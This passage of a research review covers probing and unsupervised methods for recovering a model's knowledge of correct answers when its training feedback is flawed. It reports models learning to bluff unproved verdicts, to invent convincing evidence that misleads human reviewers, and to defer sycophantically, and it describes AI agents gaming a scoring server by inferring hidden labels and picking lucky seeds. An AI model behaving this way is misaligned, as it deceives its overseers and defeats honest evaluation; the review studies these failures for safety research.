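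Removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy with switched examples from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent, and lowered its accuracy with correct examples only from 65.5 to 64.0 per cent. Two other models gained 2.7 and 0.9 points with switched examples, which is small relative to standard errors of about 1.5 points. Even in GPT-J, the switched examples had already caused much of the loss in accuracy by layer 16, where accuracy was 16 points lower than with correct examples.

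Much of the later damage came from a few attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. Some heads in the late layers attend to earlier examples similar to the current question and copy their labels. Removing five of these, about 1 per cent of all the model's heads, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and switched examples by an average of 38.9 per cent over 14 tasks, with almost no effect on accuracy with correct examples.

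The model may not have been making a mistake, because 40 examples that consistently swap two labels look like an instruction to swap them. But stopping early also helped when the labels in the prompt were random, so there was no consistent rule to follow.

*Overthinking the Truth* doesn't explain why the right answer appears first. A later paper, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), suggests a reason. It found that when the answer to every sum in a prompt was one too high, models computed the ordinary sum, then applied a change inferred from the examples. The paper argues that models treat false labels in the same way. If an error is a modification of the right answer, the model needs the right answer to produce it. Reviewers who approve anything long and confident make a different kind of error, which a model can reproduce without judging whether the answer is correct.

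### A reward for claims that nobody can check

Reinforcement learning can teach systematic errors even when no labels are wrong, if it rewards a claim that the supervisor can't check. A code reviewer can confirm a bug by finding an input that breaks the program, but passing tests don't prove that a program is correct. A model rewarded for answering "correct" without proof will therefore also be rewarded when the program has a bug. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) works out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff.

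The researchers' main task is a logic puzzle that stands in for code. Each problem gives some facts, some rules for deriving new facts, and a goal, and the model has to say whether the goal is derivable. The model supports "derivable" with a proof, and "underivable" with a refutation that lists every fact that can be derived. A checker can verify both, but the researchers deliberately rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof.

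Let b be the payment for an unproved "derivable", r the payment for a valid refutation, and p the share of the starting model's refutations that are valid. On an underivable problem, a bluff always earns b, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. The training algorithm samples n answers to each problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If k of the answers are bluffs, the expected average is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n, so a bluff beats it by

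(n − k)/n × (b − pr)

As long as the group contains both bluffs and honest attempts, this is positive when pr is below b and negative when pr is above b. Honest attempts should therefore persist when pr is above b. With p = 0.77 and b = 0.6, for example, the reward for a valid refutation has to be above about 0.78.

As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery, which gave an honest verdict a reward of r with probability p, whether or not the refutation was valid. Both rewards are worth the same at the start, but only the checker rewards the model for getting better at refutations. The table shows the percentage of underivable problems that a 3-billion-parameter model still called underivable at the end of each run.

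| pr/b at the start | Runs with the checker | Runs with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.93 | 76, 35 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 85, 68, 78, 83 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1.07 | 94, 96 | 87 |
| 3.00 | 100 | 100 |

Some runs that started with a ratio slightly below 1 avoided collapse because of the checker. At a starting ratio of 0.95, the share of valid refutations rose from 0.77 to about 0.87 during training, which lifted the ratio above 1 before honest attempts disappeared. The researchers tested seven conditions, including two code models and a mathematics task in which the safe answer was "I don't know". No run that started above 1 collapsed.

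The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the model's current success rate, weighted towards problems on which it still gives both verdicts. The term κ measures the effect of problems whose goal is derivable, since rewards for saying "derivable" on those problems also make the model more likely to say it on others. This effect fades as the model settles on the right verdict for them, which explains why runs just above 1 became less honest at first and then recovered. Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily causes the opposite error. At pr/b = 3, the two code models judged only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs to be correct, down from 80 and 74 per cent before training.

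### The same probe before and after

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to a model's activations before reinforcement learning to separate derivable from underivable problems. The probe used activations from the end of the prompt and was 99 per cent accurate. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had been trained from the same starting point and had become dishonest. These models called nearly every problem derivable, but the probe still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

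In the starting model, a probe score above zero meant "derivable", but that cut-off no longer worked in the collapsed models. There, underivable problems had average scores between 2 and 13, and derivable ones between 22 and 27. With the old cut-off, the probe called 55 to 98 per cent of underivable problems derivable. Anyone using it as a lie detector would have missed most of the bluffs, although a higher cut-off would have caught many. New probes fitted to each collapsed model with correct labels were 97.5 to 98.8 per cent accurate.

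Two features of the design make the result more convincing. The researchers fitted the probe before the flawed reward had any effect, so it can't have learned the task from the trained models. They also made each underivable problem by changing one item in one rule of a derivable problem, so the two versions have the same facts, number of rules and length, which leaves few superficial clues. On harder problems, where the probe was 90 per cent accurate before training, its AUROC in six collapsed models ranged from 0.895 to 0.953.

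This is good evidence that a flawed reward can change a model's answers while leaving the underlying distinction readable. It is weaker evidence that the distinction would survive in the company's model. Bottman and Oblomkov had fine-tuned their model on correct answers before reinforcement learning began. The flawed reward was also higher for a valid proof than for a bluff, so the model could still increase its reward by working out what was derivable. And the runs lasted at most 160 steps, on one small model and one kind of puzzle.

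A probe may not be necessary here. If a collapsed model gives "underivable" a slightly higher probability on problems that really are underivable, a better cut-off on that probability would be enough to recover the right answers.

Bottman and Oblomkov also discuss other recent work. Shi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", but probes fitted before the fine-tuning could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Nabi (2026) found that newly fitted probes stayed accurate after reinforcement learning, but the direction they relied on had rotated, so an older probe could fail. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) trained models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. A probe fitted on such tasks separated cheating programs from honest ones, but general deception probes did much worse.

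### Models that became more persuasive

The general deception probe that Wen and colleagues tried also did badly. Their models are closer to the company's, because the researchers planted no errors and used ordinary RLHF with rewards that only partly tracked correctness. The hurried reviewers judged the results but didn't supply the training feedback. For questions about passages, the feedback came from two reward models, one trained on judgements made without a time limit and the other on public votes comparing chatbots. Programs earned reward for passing the two easiest tests.

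Reviewers approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after this training, although the models were hardly more accurate. The model that answered questions about passages invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that reviewers look for first. Its wrong programs could pass every test a reviewer wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests in training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less.

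Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the set-up caused much of this. The training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward models weren't given the stories, so they could only reward an argument for sounding right. When they repeated the training for one of the two reward models, with a newer language model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again, the model learned little. They didn't repeat the study with human reviewers. They accept that training on human feedback can create a reason to mislead people, but object to using this study to measure how strongly it does so.

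The criticism also affects what the study can show about representation, because a model that has read only the opening of a story can't represent the answer to a question about its ending, and a probe therefore couldn't detect it. Wen and colleagues tested their probe on the programs, where the set-up did less damage but still cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

The probe was also a poor test of whether the model represented its programs as wrong. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the original probe from the difference between a model's activations when answering yes and when answering no to "Are you a helpful AI?". It may have succeeded on a model with a planted trigger by detecting the trigger. Wen and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network and tried many settings, but this didn't help. A model that has learned which programs pass easy tests needn't represent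 anything like an intention to deceive. It might still represent that a program is wrong, but testing that would require a probe fitted to correct and incorrect programs.

### Reading the feedback itself

A model can represent its reviewers' verdicts separately from the truth only if it has learned how they judge. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) measured how closely small models' activations reflected the feedback used to train them.

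In one task, the reward came from a list of words that people had rated from very negative to very positive. Probes were used to estimate each word's rating from the activations of three trained models. The estimates barely matched the true order of the ratings, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.09, and only the highest was statistically significant. The estimates had the right sign for 76 to 92 per cent of words, but for one model the estimate for "precious" was −0.81, while people had given it 2.7. The estimates were worse for words that the model rarely produced, perhaps because it had received little feedback on them.

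The other tasks used comparisons between whole answers. Marks and colleagues trained some models to prefer helpful, harmless answers and others to prefer toxic ones. In both cases, probes separated text that the feedback favoured from text that it didn't with at least 99.8 per cent accuracy. Since the two sets of feedback favoured opposite kinds of text, the activations probably distinguished toxic from harmless text whichever one the training rewarded. The base models may already have done so. Accuracy here also means agreement with the feedback, so a probe could score perfectly even if the model had learned all of the feedback's errors.

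### Giving way to a user's mistake

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is a systematic error that earlier researchers have traced to human preference data. A sycophantic model may or may not represent the right answer, depending on why it agrees. If it can't detect the user's error, its activations may not contain the right answer.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) separates cases where a model defers to the user under uncertainty from cases where it defers despite knowing the answer. It checks whether the model can solve each problem before the user applies any pressure, and varies how hard the user's claim is to check, for example by adding unknowns to a system of equations. With the maximum amount of reasoning, models correctly answered problems on which they had previously deferred. At least some of the deference may therefore have occurred because the models had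 not worked out the answer, rather than because they were withholding it.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) takes a similar precaution in building data for sycophancy probes. It keeps only facts that a model judges correctly, then has a user press a true or a false claim in one of ten formats. In its test pairs, the assistant gives the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right", to both claims, so the wording of the reply can't show whether the assistant has given in to a false claim.

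Other sycophancy probes detect the sycophancy itself rather than the truth. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trains probes to detect when a model has abandoned a correct answer for an incorrect one, then uses the directions they find to change the model's behaviour. A company could use such a probe as a warning, but it wouldn't supply the right answer. The directions may also have little influence in some models. When Paulo and colleagues tried to steer Mamba and a similar transformer along sycophancy directions, the effect was very weak.

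*Sycophantic Anchors* makes the stronger claim that its probes probably detect models actively suppressing the correct answer, but the probes' predictions don't establish that. The probes were only 67 to 73 per cent accurate for one model, Falcon, and the paper concedes that Falcon's sycophancy may be mostly a matter of wording.

Models can also learn false claims from training documents and act on them. Højmark and colleagues' invented memos about a grader changed how their models behaved. A probe might fail to find the truth in such a model because the model now represents the false claim as true. Harding's test for misrepresentation could help show whether the model represents the claim as true or is only repeating it.

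### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Source of the errors | Correct answers in task training? | What the probe was fitted to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Labels that follow a mistaken rule for Bob | Yes, for Alice | Correct labels for Alice | 89% of the AUROC gap recovered, 75% on harder questions |
| Paulo and colleagues | The same | Yes, for Alice | Correct labels for Alice's easy questions | Average AUROC of 0.76 for Mamba, with some tasks near chance |
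| Halawi and colleagues | Switched labels in the prompt | No task training | Nothing; the model's own output step | GPT-J 47.7% accurate at layer 16, 37.4% at the output |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Payment for an unproved verdict | Yes, before reinforcement learning | Correct labels, before reinforcement learning | AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 after honesty collapsed |
| Wen and colleagues (programs) | Reward for passing two easy tests | Yes, before RLHF | Based on a probe for planted deception | Close to chance |
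| Marks and colleagues | Word ratings or comparisons | No separate target | Estimates of the feedback | Weak for single words, at least 99.8% for whole texts |
| *Sycophantic Anchors* | A user's wrong suggestion | No task training | The model's own answer probabilities | Predicts how far the model leans towards the suggestion |

Whenever a probe nearly recovered the full target, the model had also trained on correct answers to the same kind of question. The students that Burns and colleagues trained with a weak supervisor had no such answers, but the probe results don't show what happened on the questions the supervisor got wrong.

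A variant of the quirky models could test the company's case more directly. Researchers would drop Alice's prompts and train only on Bob's labels, which would follow a rule that is right for some kinds of question and wrong for others. Before and after this training, they would fit the same type of probe using correct labels and measure its accuracy on each kind of question. If accuracy fell only on the kinds the rule gets wrong, the errors in Bob's labels would be the likely cause.

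## Eliciting the target without trusted labels

Nearly all the probes that recovered right answers from misled models were trained on correct labels. The company has only its 1,000 verdicts, which can't by themselves show which long, confident answers are wrong. A method that uses no trusted labels must instead rely on an assumption about the model. It might assume that the model's confident opinions are usually right, or that the truth is the most coherent way to label the data. The company can trust such a method only if the assumption holds for the answers its reviewers misjudge.

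### Letting the student disagree

The extra training term that Burns and colleagues used to reward confident predictions, known as the confidence loss, assumes that a student is usually right when it confidently disagrees with its supervisor. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives its simplest form. Let f be the student's probability that an answer is correct and w the supervisor's label, which may also be a probability. Let f̂ be the student's own prediction after rounding, so that it is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The penalty is

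L = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

where CE is cross-entropy and α sets how much the student's own opinion counts. This is the same as training the student on a blended label, (1 − α)w + αf̂.

Suppose the supervisor's label is 0.9, the student's prediction is 0.3, and α and t are both 0.5. The blended label is 0.45, so training on this example pulls the student up towards 0.45 but not across the threshold. If the student had started at 0.6, the blended label would have been 0.95. The student's early predictions therefore strongly affect its final ones, which helps if pretraining has made the early ones accurate and hurts otherwise. EleutherAI sets t to the median of the student's last 32 predictions, so about half of them round to "correct", which adds the assumption that correct and incorrect answers are roughly equally common.

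The confidence loss raised the median PGR on Burns and colleagues' language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On many tasks the student recovered almost the whole gap. The loss also reduced the benefit of using true rather than weak labels to decide when to stop training, from about 15 points of PGR to about 5 when the gap between the two models was large. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it. It also did little good, or some harm, on tasks where larger models do worse even with true labels.

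EleutherAI's replication gave a mixed result. Its student was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and its supervisor was Qwen1.5 with half a billion. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets. If the two were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. But tests that also account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the confidence loss must have done worse by a fairly large margin on some datasets. EleutherAI points out that Burns and colleagues also saw little effect with models of this size. The replication therefore doesn't contradict the original result, but it gives little support to using the method on such models.

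EleutherAI also trained probes on the weak labels, using the student's activations from before fine-tuning. It used the probes to answer the questions directly, to drop the 10 per cent of labels furthest from the probes' predictions, or to relabel the training data. All three methods did worse overall than plain weak-to-strong training. Using the trained student to relabel its own training data for a fresh copy didn't consistently help either. EleutherAI suspects that, after many rounds of this, a student would end up with whatever function is easiest for it to learn, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

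### Correcting labels by Bayes' rule

EleutherAI suggests interpreting weak-to-strong improvement using Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. The labels fit the supervisor's habits better than they fit the truth, but the student's prior may favor the truth. The same rule can also correct individual labels.

Suppose a supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time, on correct and incorrect answers alike. It approves an answer that the base model gives a 0.9 probability of being incorrect. Incorrect answers get approval 30 per cent of the time and correct ones 70 per cent of the time, so

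P(incorrect, given approval) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The approval lowers the probability of "incorrect" from 0.9 to 0.79, so the corrected label is still "incorrect". This supervisor's verdict changes the base model's label only when the base model's confidence is below 70 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the base model's probabilities are accurate and that its errors are independent of the supervisor's. Suppose the base model also favours long, confident answers, and gives a wrong one a 0.9 probability of being correct. If the supervisor approves the answer, that probability rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95, because the calculation counts one bias as two pieces of evidence. If the supervisor is one of the few who reject it, the probability is still 0.79, and the method overturns a correct verdict. Such a shared bias is quite plausible, since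 Wu's reward models relied more on length as their training labels got noisier.

More precise error rates would help, but they are hard to get. If reviewers approve every long, confident answer, right or wrong, their approval carries no information about such answers, and applying Bayes' rule should leave the base model's probabilities unchanged. But if the base model gives one of these answers a 0.6 probability of being incorrect, using the reviewers' average accuracy of 70 per cent lowers that to 0.39, and the method wrongly accepts the answer. The method can't detect that these approvals are uninformative without another judgment of the same answers. Without trusted labels, the only one available is the base model's, and a base model with the same bias will make the reviewers look reliable.

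### Searching for a direction that behaves like truth

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, ignores the supervisor altogether and fits a linear probe with no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and assume that few other features in a language model behave this way. The method has four steps:

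1. Make two copies of each question, one answered "Yes" and the other "No".
2. Run both copies through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and do the same for the "No" copies. This removes most of the difference that comes from the words themselves.
4. Fit a probe that turns each copy's activations into a probability that the copy is true.

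If p₊ is the probe's probability for the "Yes" copy and p₋ its probability for the "No" copy, the loss for each question is

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the other term penalises low confidence. That term is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

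The loss does not determine the probe's sign. A probe that gives the true copy 0.1 and the false copy 0.9 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1. In their tests, Burns, Ye and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, which uses true labels for that one choice. They also describe how statements joined by "and" could, in principle, determine the sign without labels. The company could choose the reading that agrees with most of its verdicts, which should be safe as long as the probe tracks something close to correctness.

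Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 per cent accurate, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after an adjustment to balance them. A probe trained on true labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns, Ye and colleagues also tested whether they could mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were not misled, but one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. This is limited evidence that a probe can find the target without labels even when the model's output follows mistakes in the prompt.

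### The most prominent feature

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, object that the CCS loss is not specific to truth. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. If the question has the property, the probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" copy and 0 for the "No" copy. If it doesn't, the outputs are swapped. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe might not be able to express them, and training might not find them. But in those cases, something other than the loss makes CCS find the truth.

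Their experiments show that it often finds something else. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, perfectly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Two standard ways of finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, gave similar results.

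A more realistic version replaced the random word with the opinion of a fictional expert whom, according to the prompt, everybody copies. The probes then predicted the expert's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another version, the prompt described the expert's views only in general terms, and nearly half of the CCS probes still learned the expert's opinion on the texts where it differed from the truth. A model with additional training to follow instructions was less affected, and Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

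In plots of the activations, the reviews still separated by sentiment, though less clearly than by the expert's opinion. The model represented both, and nothing in the method favored sentiment, the target. The company should expect the same problem, since a model just trained on 1,000 verdicts may well represent approval more prominently than correctness.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made similar predictions to PCA, which doesn't use the CCS loss and just takes the direction in which the differences between "Yes" and "No" copies vary most. Most of the success of CCS probably comes from the paired prompts, with the consistency condition adding little. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what it predicts some character would say.

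### Labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) looks for coherence across a whole dataset. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, assume that the base model already has the concept the trainers want, and that correct labels are the ones that best fit together under it. They score a set of labels D by

U(D) = α × M(D) − I(D)

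M is mutual predictability. For each example, the base model is given all the other labelled examples in the prompt and assigns a probability to the remaining label. M is the sum of the logs of these probabilities. I counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked correct, or answer A rated better than B and B better than A. Without I, labelling everything "true" could score well, since each label would then be easy to predict from the rest.

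There are far too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favouring those with a logical link to examples that already have labels. The search can also return to an example and change its label.
3. Give it the label that the base model finds most likely in light of the others. If this creates a contradiction, choose the consistent labels with the highest score.
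4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep it anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

The search accepts a change that lowers U by 1 about 90 per cent of the time at the start and about 46 per cent after 1,000 steps. Accepting such changes lets it leave a set of labels that no single change would improve. Once the search ends, the researchers train the base model on the labels or put them in its prompt.

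They tested ICM with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples for the same model trained on labels from different sources, and for the best CCS probe.

| Task | True labels | Crowdsourced labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths solutions | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
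| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

ICM nearly matched true labels, and it beat crowdsourced labels by 2.5 points on the comparison of answers, the task closest to the company's. However, the test labels for that task were the majority vote of four people, which removes many random errors but keeps any mistake that most people make. The gain is therefore weak evidence on whether ICM can avoid a shared human bias. The gender task is better evidence because it has a factual answer that people are bad at guessing. Five people were right about 60 per cent of the time, and ICM about 80 per cent.

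ICM's labels also worked better in prompts than true labels with the same number of random errors added. This seems to conflict with the rule that random errors do less harm than systematic ones. The likely explanation is that ICM's errors fall on examples the model would have gotten wrong anyway, so they do little harm, whereas random errors also fall on examples it would have gotten right.

ICM can't find a concept that isn't already salient to the base model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to pick the better poem in each pair. ICM did no better than chance. The same limit applies to standards peculiar to one company, though correctness is a much more familiar concept.

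In a larger test, the researchers used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons with the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on high-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from a different Anthropic reward model, so they would not reveal any bias that model shares with one of the two used in training. When the researchers evaluated the reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average than the one trained with ICM.

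### How much of the method is necessary

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later tried to get the same gains with simpler methods, and their findings cast some doubt on how much these results prove. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap between the base model's unaided accuracy and its accuracy with many true labels. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so on some tasks most of the gap closed just because the examples showed the model the format.

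They then had the model label some examples, removed contradictions, and used the results as the examples in the next prompt. Repeating this closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap when they used prompting and 91 to 99 per cent when they used fine-tuning. When they ran the published ICM code, label accuracy on the comparisons of answers rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46. Without true labels, nobody would know to stop at the peak. ICM also took hours on four powerful chips to label 256 examples.

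Shrivastava and colleagues found a leak in the misconceptions task as well. Its consistency rule required answers to the same question to get the same label whenever their true labels matched. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about Europe's largest city that isn't a capital. The method had to give all four the same label, so recognising one error was enough to get all four right. The 90.9 per cent in the table therefore depends partly on true labels. The rules for the mathematics and comparison tasks don't have this problem.

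True labels also had a larger advantage when there was more data. With roughly 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained around 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at that size. Their explanation is that a large set of true labels teaches the model something new, while methods that only draw out existing knowledge cannot.

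### Coherence as a form of regularisation

Why should labels that fit together be true? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theoretical answer. They define the coherence of a set of answers y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on as

χ = log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer after seeing the earlier ones. If the model follows the laws of probability exactly, the order doesn't matter and χ is the log of the probability of the whole set. Its negative is the number of bits needed to write the answers down in the most efficient code based on the model. ICM optimises a close relative of χ, in which each label depends on all the others and not only the earlier ones.

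The most coherent set of answers may not contain the most likely answer to each question. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model gives a 30 per cent probability that someone puts mayonnaise on a burger and 35 per cent that they use mustard. For fries, it gives 30 per cent to mayonnaise and 35 per cent to ketchup. But people who put mayonnaise on one always put it on the other, so mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries.

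Preferring coherent answers is a form of regularisation, because it penalises sets of answers that need long descriptions. Suppose N questions, drawn at random, have correct labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of any set of answers on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those N by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

If a set takes 100 bits to describe and N is 10,000, its overall accuracy is within about 10 percentage points of its accuracy on the labelled questions, with 95 per cent confidence. The bound is tightest when the true answers have a short description, which is the theoretical reason for using a pretrained model as the source of P. Qiu and colleagues show that the best choice is the model closest to the process that generated the data. They note that this choice is optimal only for a lower bound on worst-case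 accuracy, and that they haven't compared it with other kinds of regularisation.

The bound uses correct labels, so it doesn't explain how a model could learn the truth without them. Qiu and colleagues argue that in practice the model gets the truth from pretraining, and they conjecture that optimising coherence alone then has roughly the same effect as optimising it together with accuracy on labelled data. They also appeal to pretraining to answer the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent. A falsehood that conflicts with most of the pretraining text will have a long description, and further reasoning should expose more of its contradictions. This answer is reasonable for isolated falsehoods but weaker for a mistake that is common throughout human writing, such as giving confident claims too much credit. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether coherence is enough to single out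 the right answers.

Their own experiments are small. A model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems in light of its other answers, and its accuracy rose from about 25 to 36 per cent. The average of each run's best round was 46 per cent, so many runs got worse after their peak. In another test, GPT-5 wrote solutions that were meant to be wrong but convincing, and a tiny judge model gave them higher probabilities than honest ones. The honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much the solutions to related problems helped to predict each other. This is encouraging for the company's problem, where the wrong answers are also convincing. But GPT-5 wrote its wrong solutions on instruction, and errors that arise in training may not conflict with related answers in the same way.

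### An automated search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They had three kinds of data, all with yes-or-no labels:

| Task | Training and ordinary test data | Test data of a different kind |
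|---|---|---|
| Which chat answer is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Whether a maths solution is correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Whether a program is correct | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat data, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each from a different vague starting idea. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. After five days they reached a PGR of 0.97, nearly the accuracy of a student trained on true labels. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

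Several of the methods they found use the student's hidden states (its activations). The best of these scored 0.93 and builds on CCS. It shows the student each pair of answers in both orders, fits a CCS probe at every layer, keeps the probe with the lowest loss, and uses the weak labels to set its sign. Training then favours examples where the probe and the weak label agree. Finally, the method makes small random changes to the student and keeps those that make its choices more confident and less dependent on the order of the two answers. Sixteen versions of the student vote on the result.

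Another method, overlap density, scored 0.75. It trains only on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's representations. Among other things, it checks whether a probe can predict the label from the activations and whether similar examples share a label. This should remove scattered errors, but it would probably keep the company's errors, since approving everything long and confident is a highly predictable pattern.

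A third method, which scored 0.78, is a more elaborate version of the correction by Bayes' rule. It takes the prior from the base model's preferences under several prompts and estimates how the supervisor's error rates vary from example to example. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the corrected label relies on the base model's preferences instead. The method then trains the student on the corrected labels, re-estimates the error rates from the student's predictions, and repeats the process.

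The 0.97 relied indirectly on the true labels. The agents never saw them, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR that a server calculated from those labels. The finished methods use no trusted labels, but the agents needed many of these checks to choose them. The company couldn't run this search on its own data because it has no true labels to calculate a PGR from, so it could only borrow a method that worked elsewhere.

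How well the methods generalise to new tasks is therefore more important than the top score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied two of the best methods to mathematics and code, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code. It relied heavily on the student's unaided judgement, which was much weaker on code.

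The researchers also tried the method based on Bayes' rule on Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's production data and training system. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The base model's preferences between answers were close to even, and Bayes' rule can't correct labels much with such a weak prior. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences too simply, by having the model pick A or B without reasoning first.

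The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and told the student to choose it. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct programs. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed one prediction at a time and inferred the true label from the change in score. The researchers disqualified such entries and used the chat data for the main search because it was harder to cheat on. They had not predicted these tricks, even though they had tried to remove shortcuts from the data beforehand. Some of the shortcuts the agents found in mathematics and code still worked when tested on new data.

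### Harder tests

Most tests so far used data that suit these methods: the target was the most prominent thing in the data, correct and incorrect examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages one at a time. On Llama 3.1 models, they tested CCS, PCA, repeated self-labelling, probes trained on easy cases, and several combinations. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

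**Features more prominent than truth.** The researchers gave a model one right and one wrong solution to each school maths problem. When they added to the prompt that a professor favoured one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation in one solution, and less than 2 with a change of tense. An authority's opinion is apparently much more prominent to the model than punctuation.

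The same thing happened with naturally occurring features. In a set of political claims, each claim was labeled for factual accuracy and, as an unrelated feature, for left or right leaning. When the prompt asked whether the claims were accurate, every group of methods except one, which combined many PCA directions, gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. That group did less well on online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method's answers matched general toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

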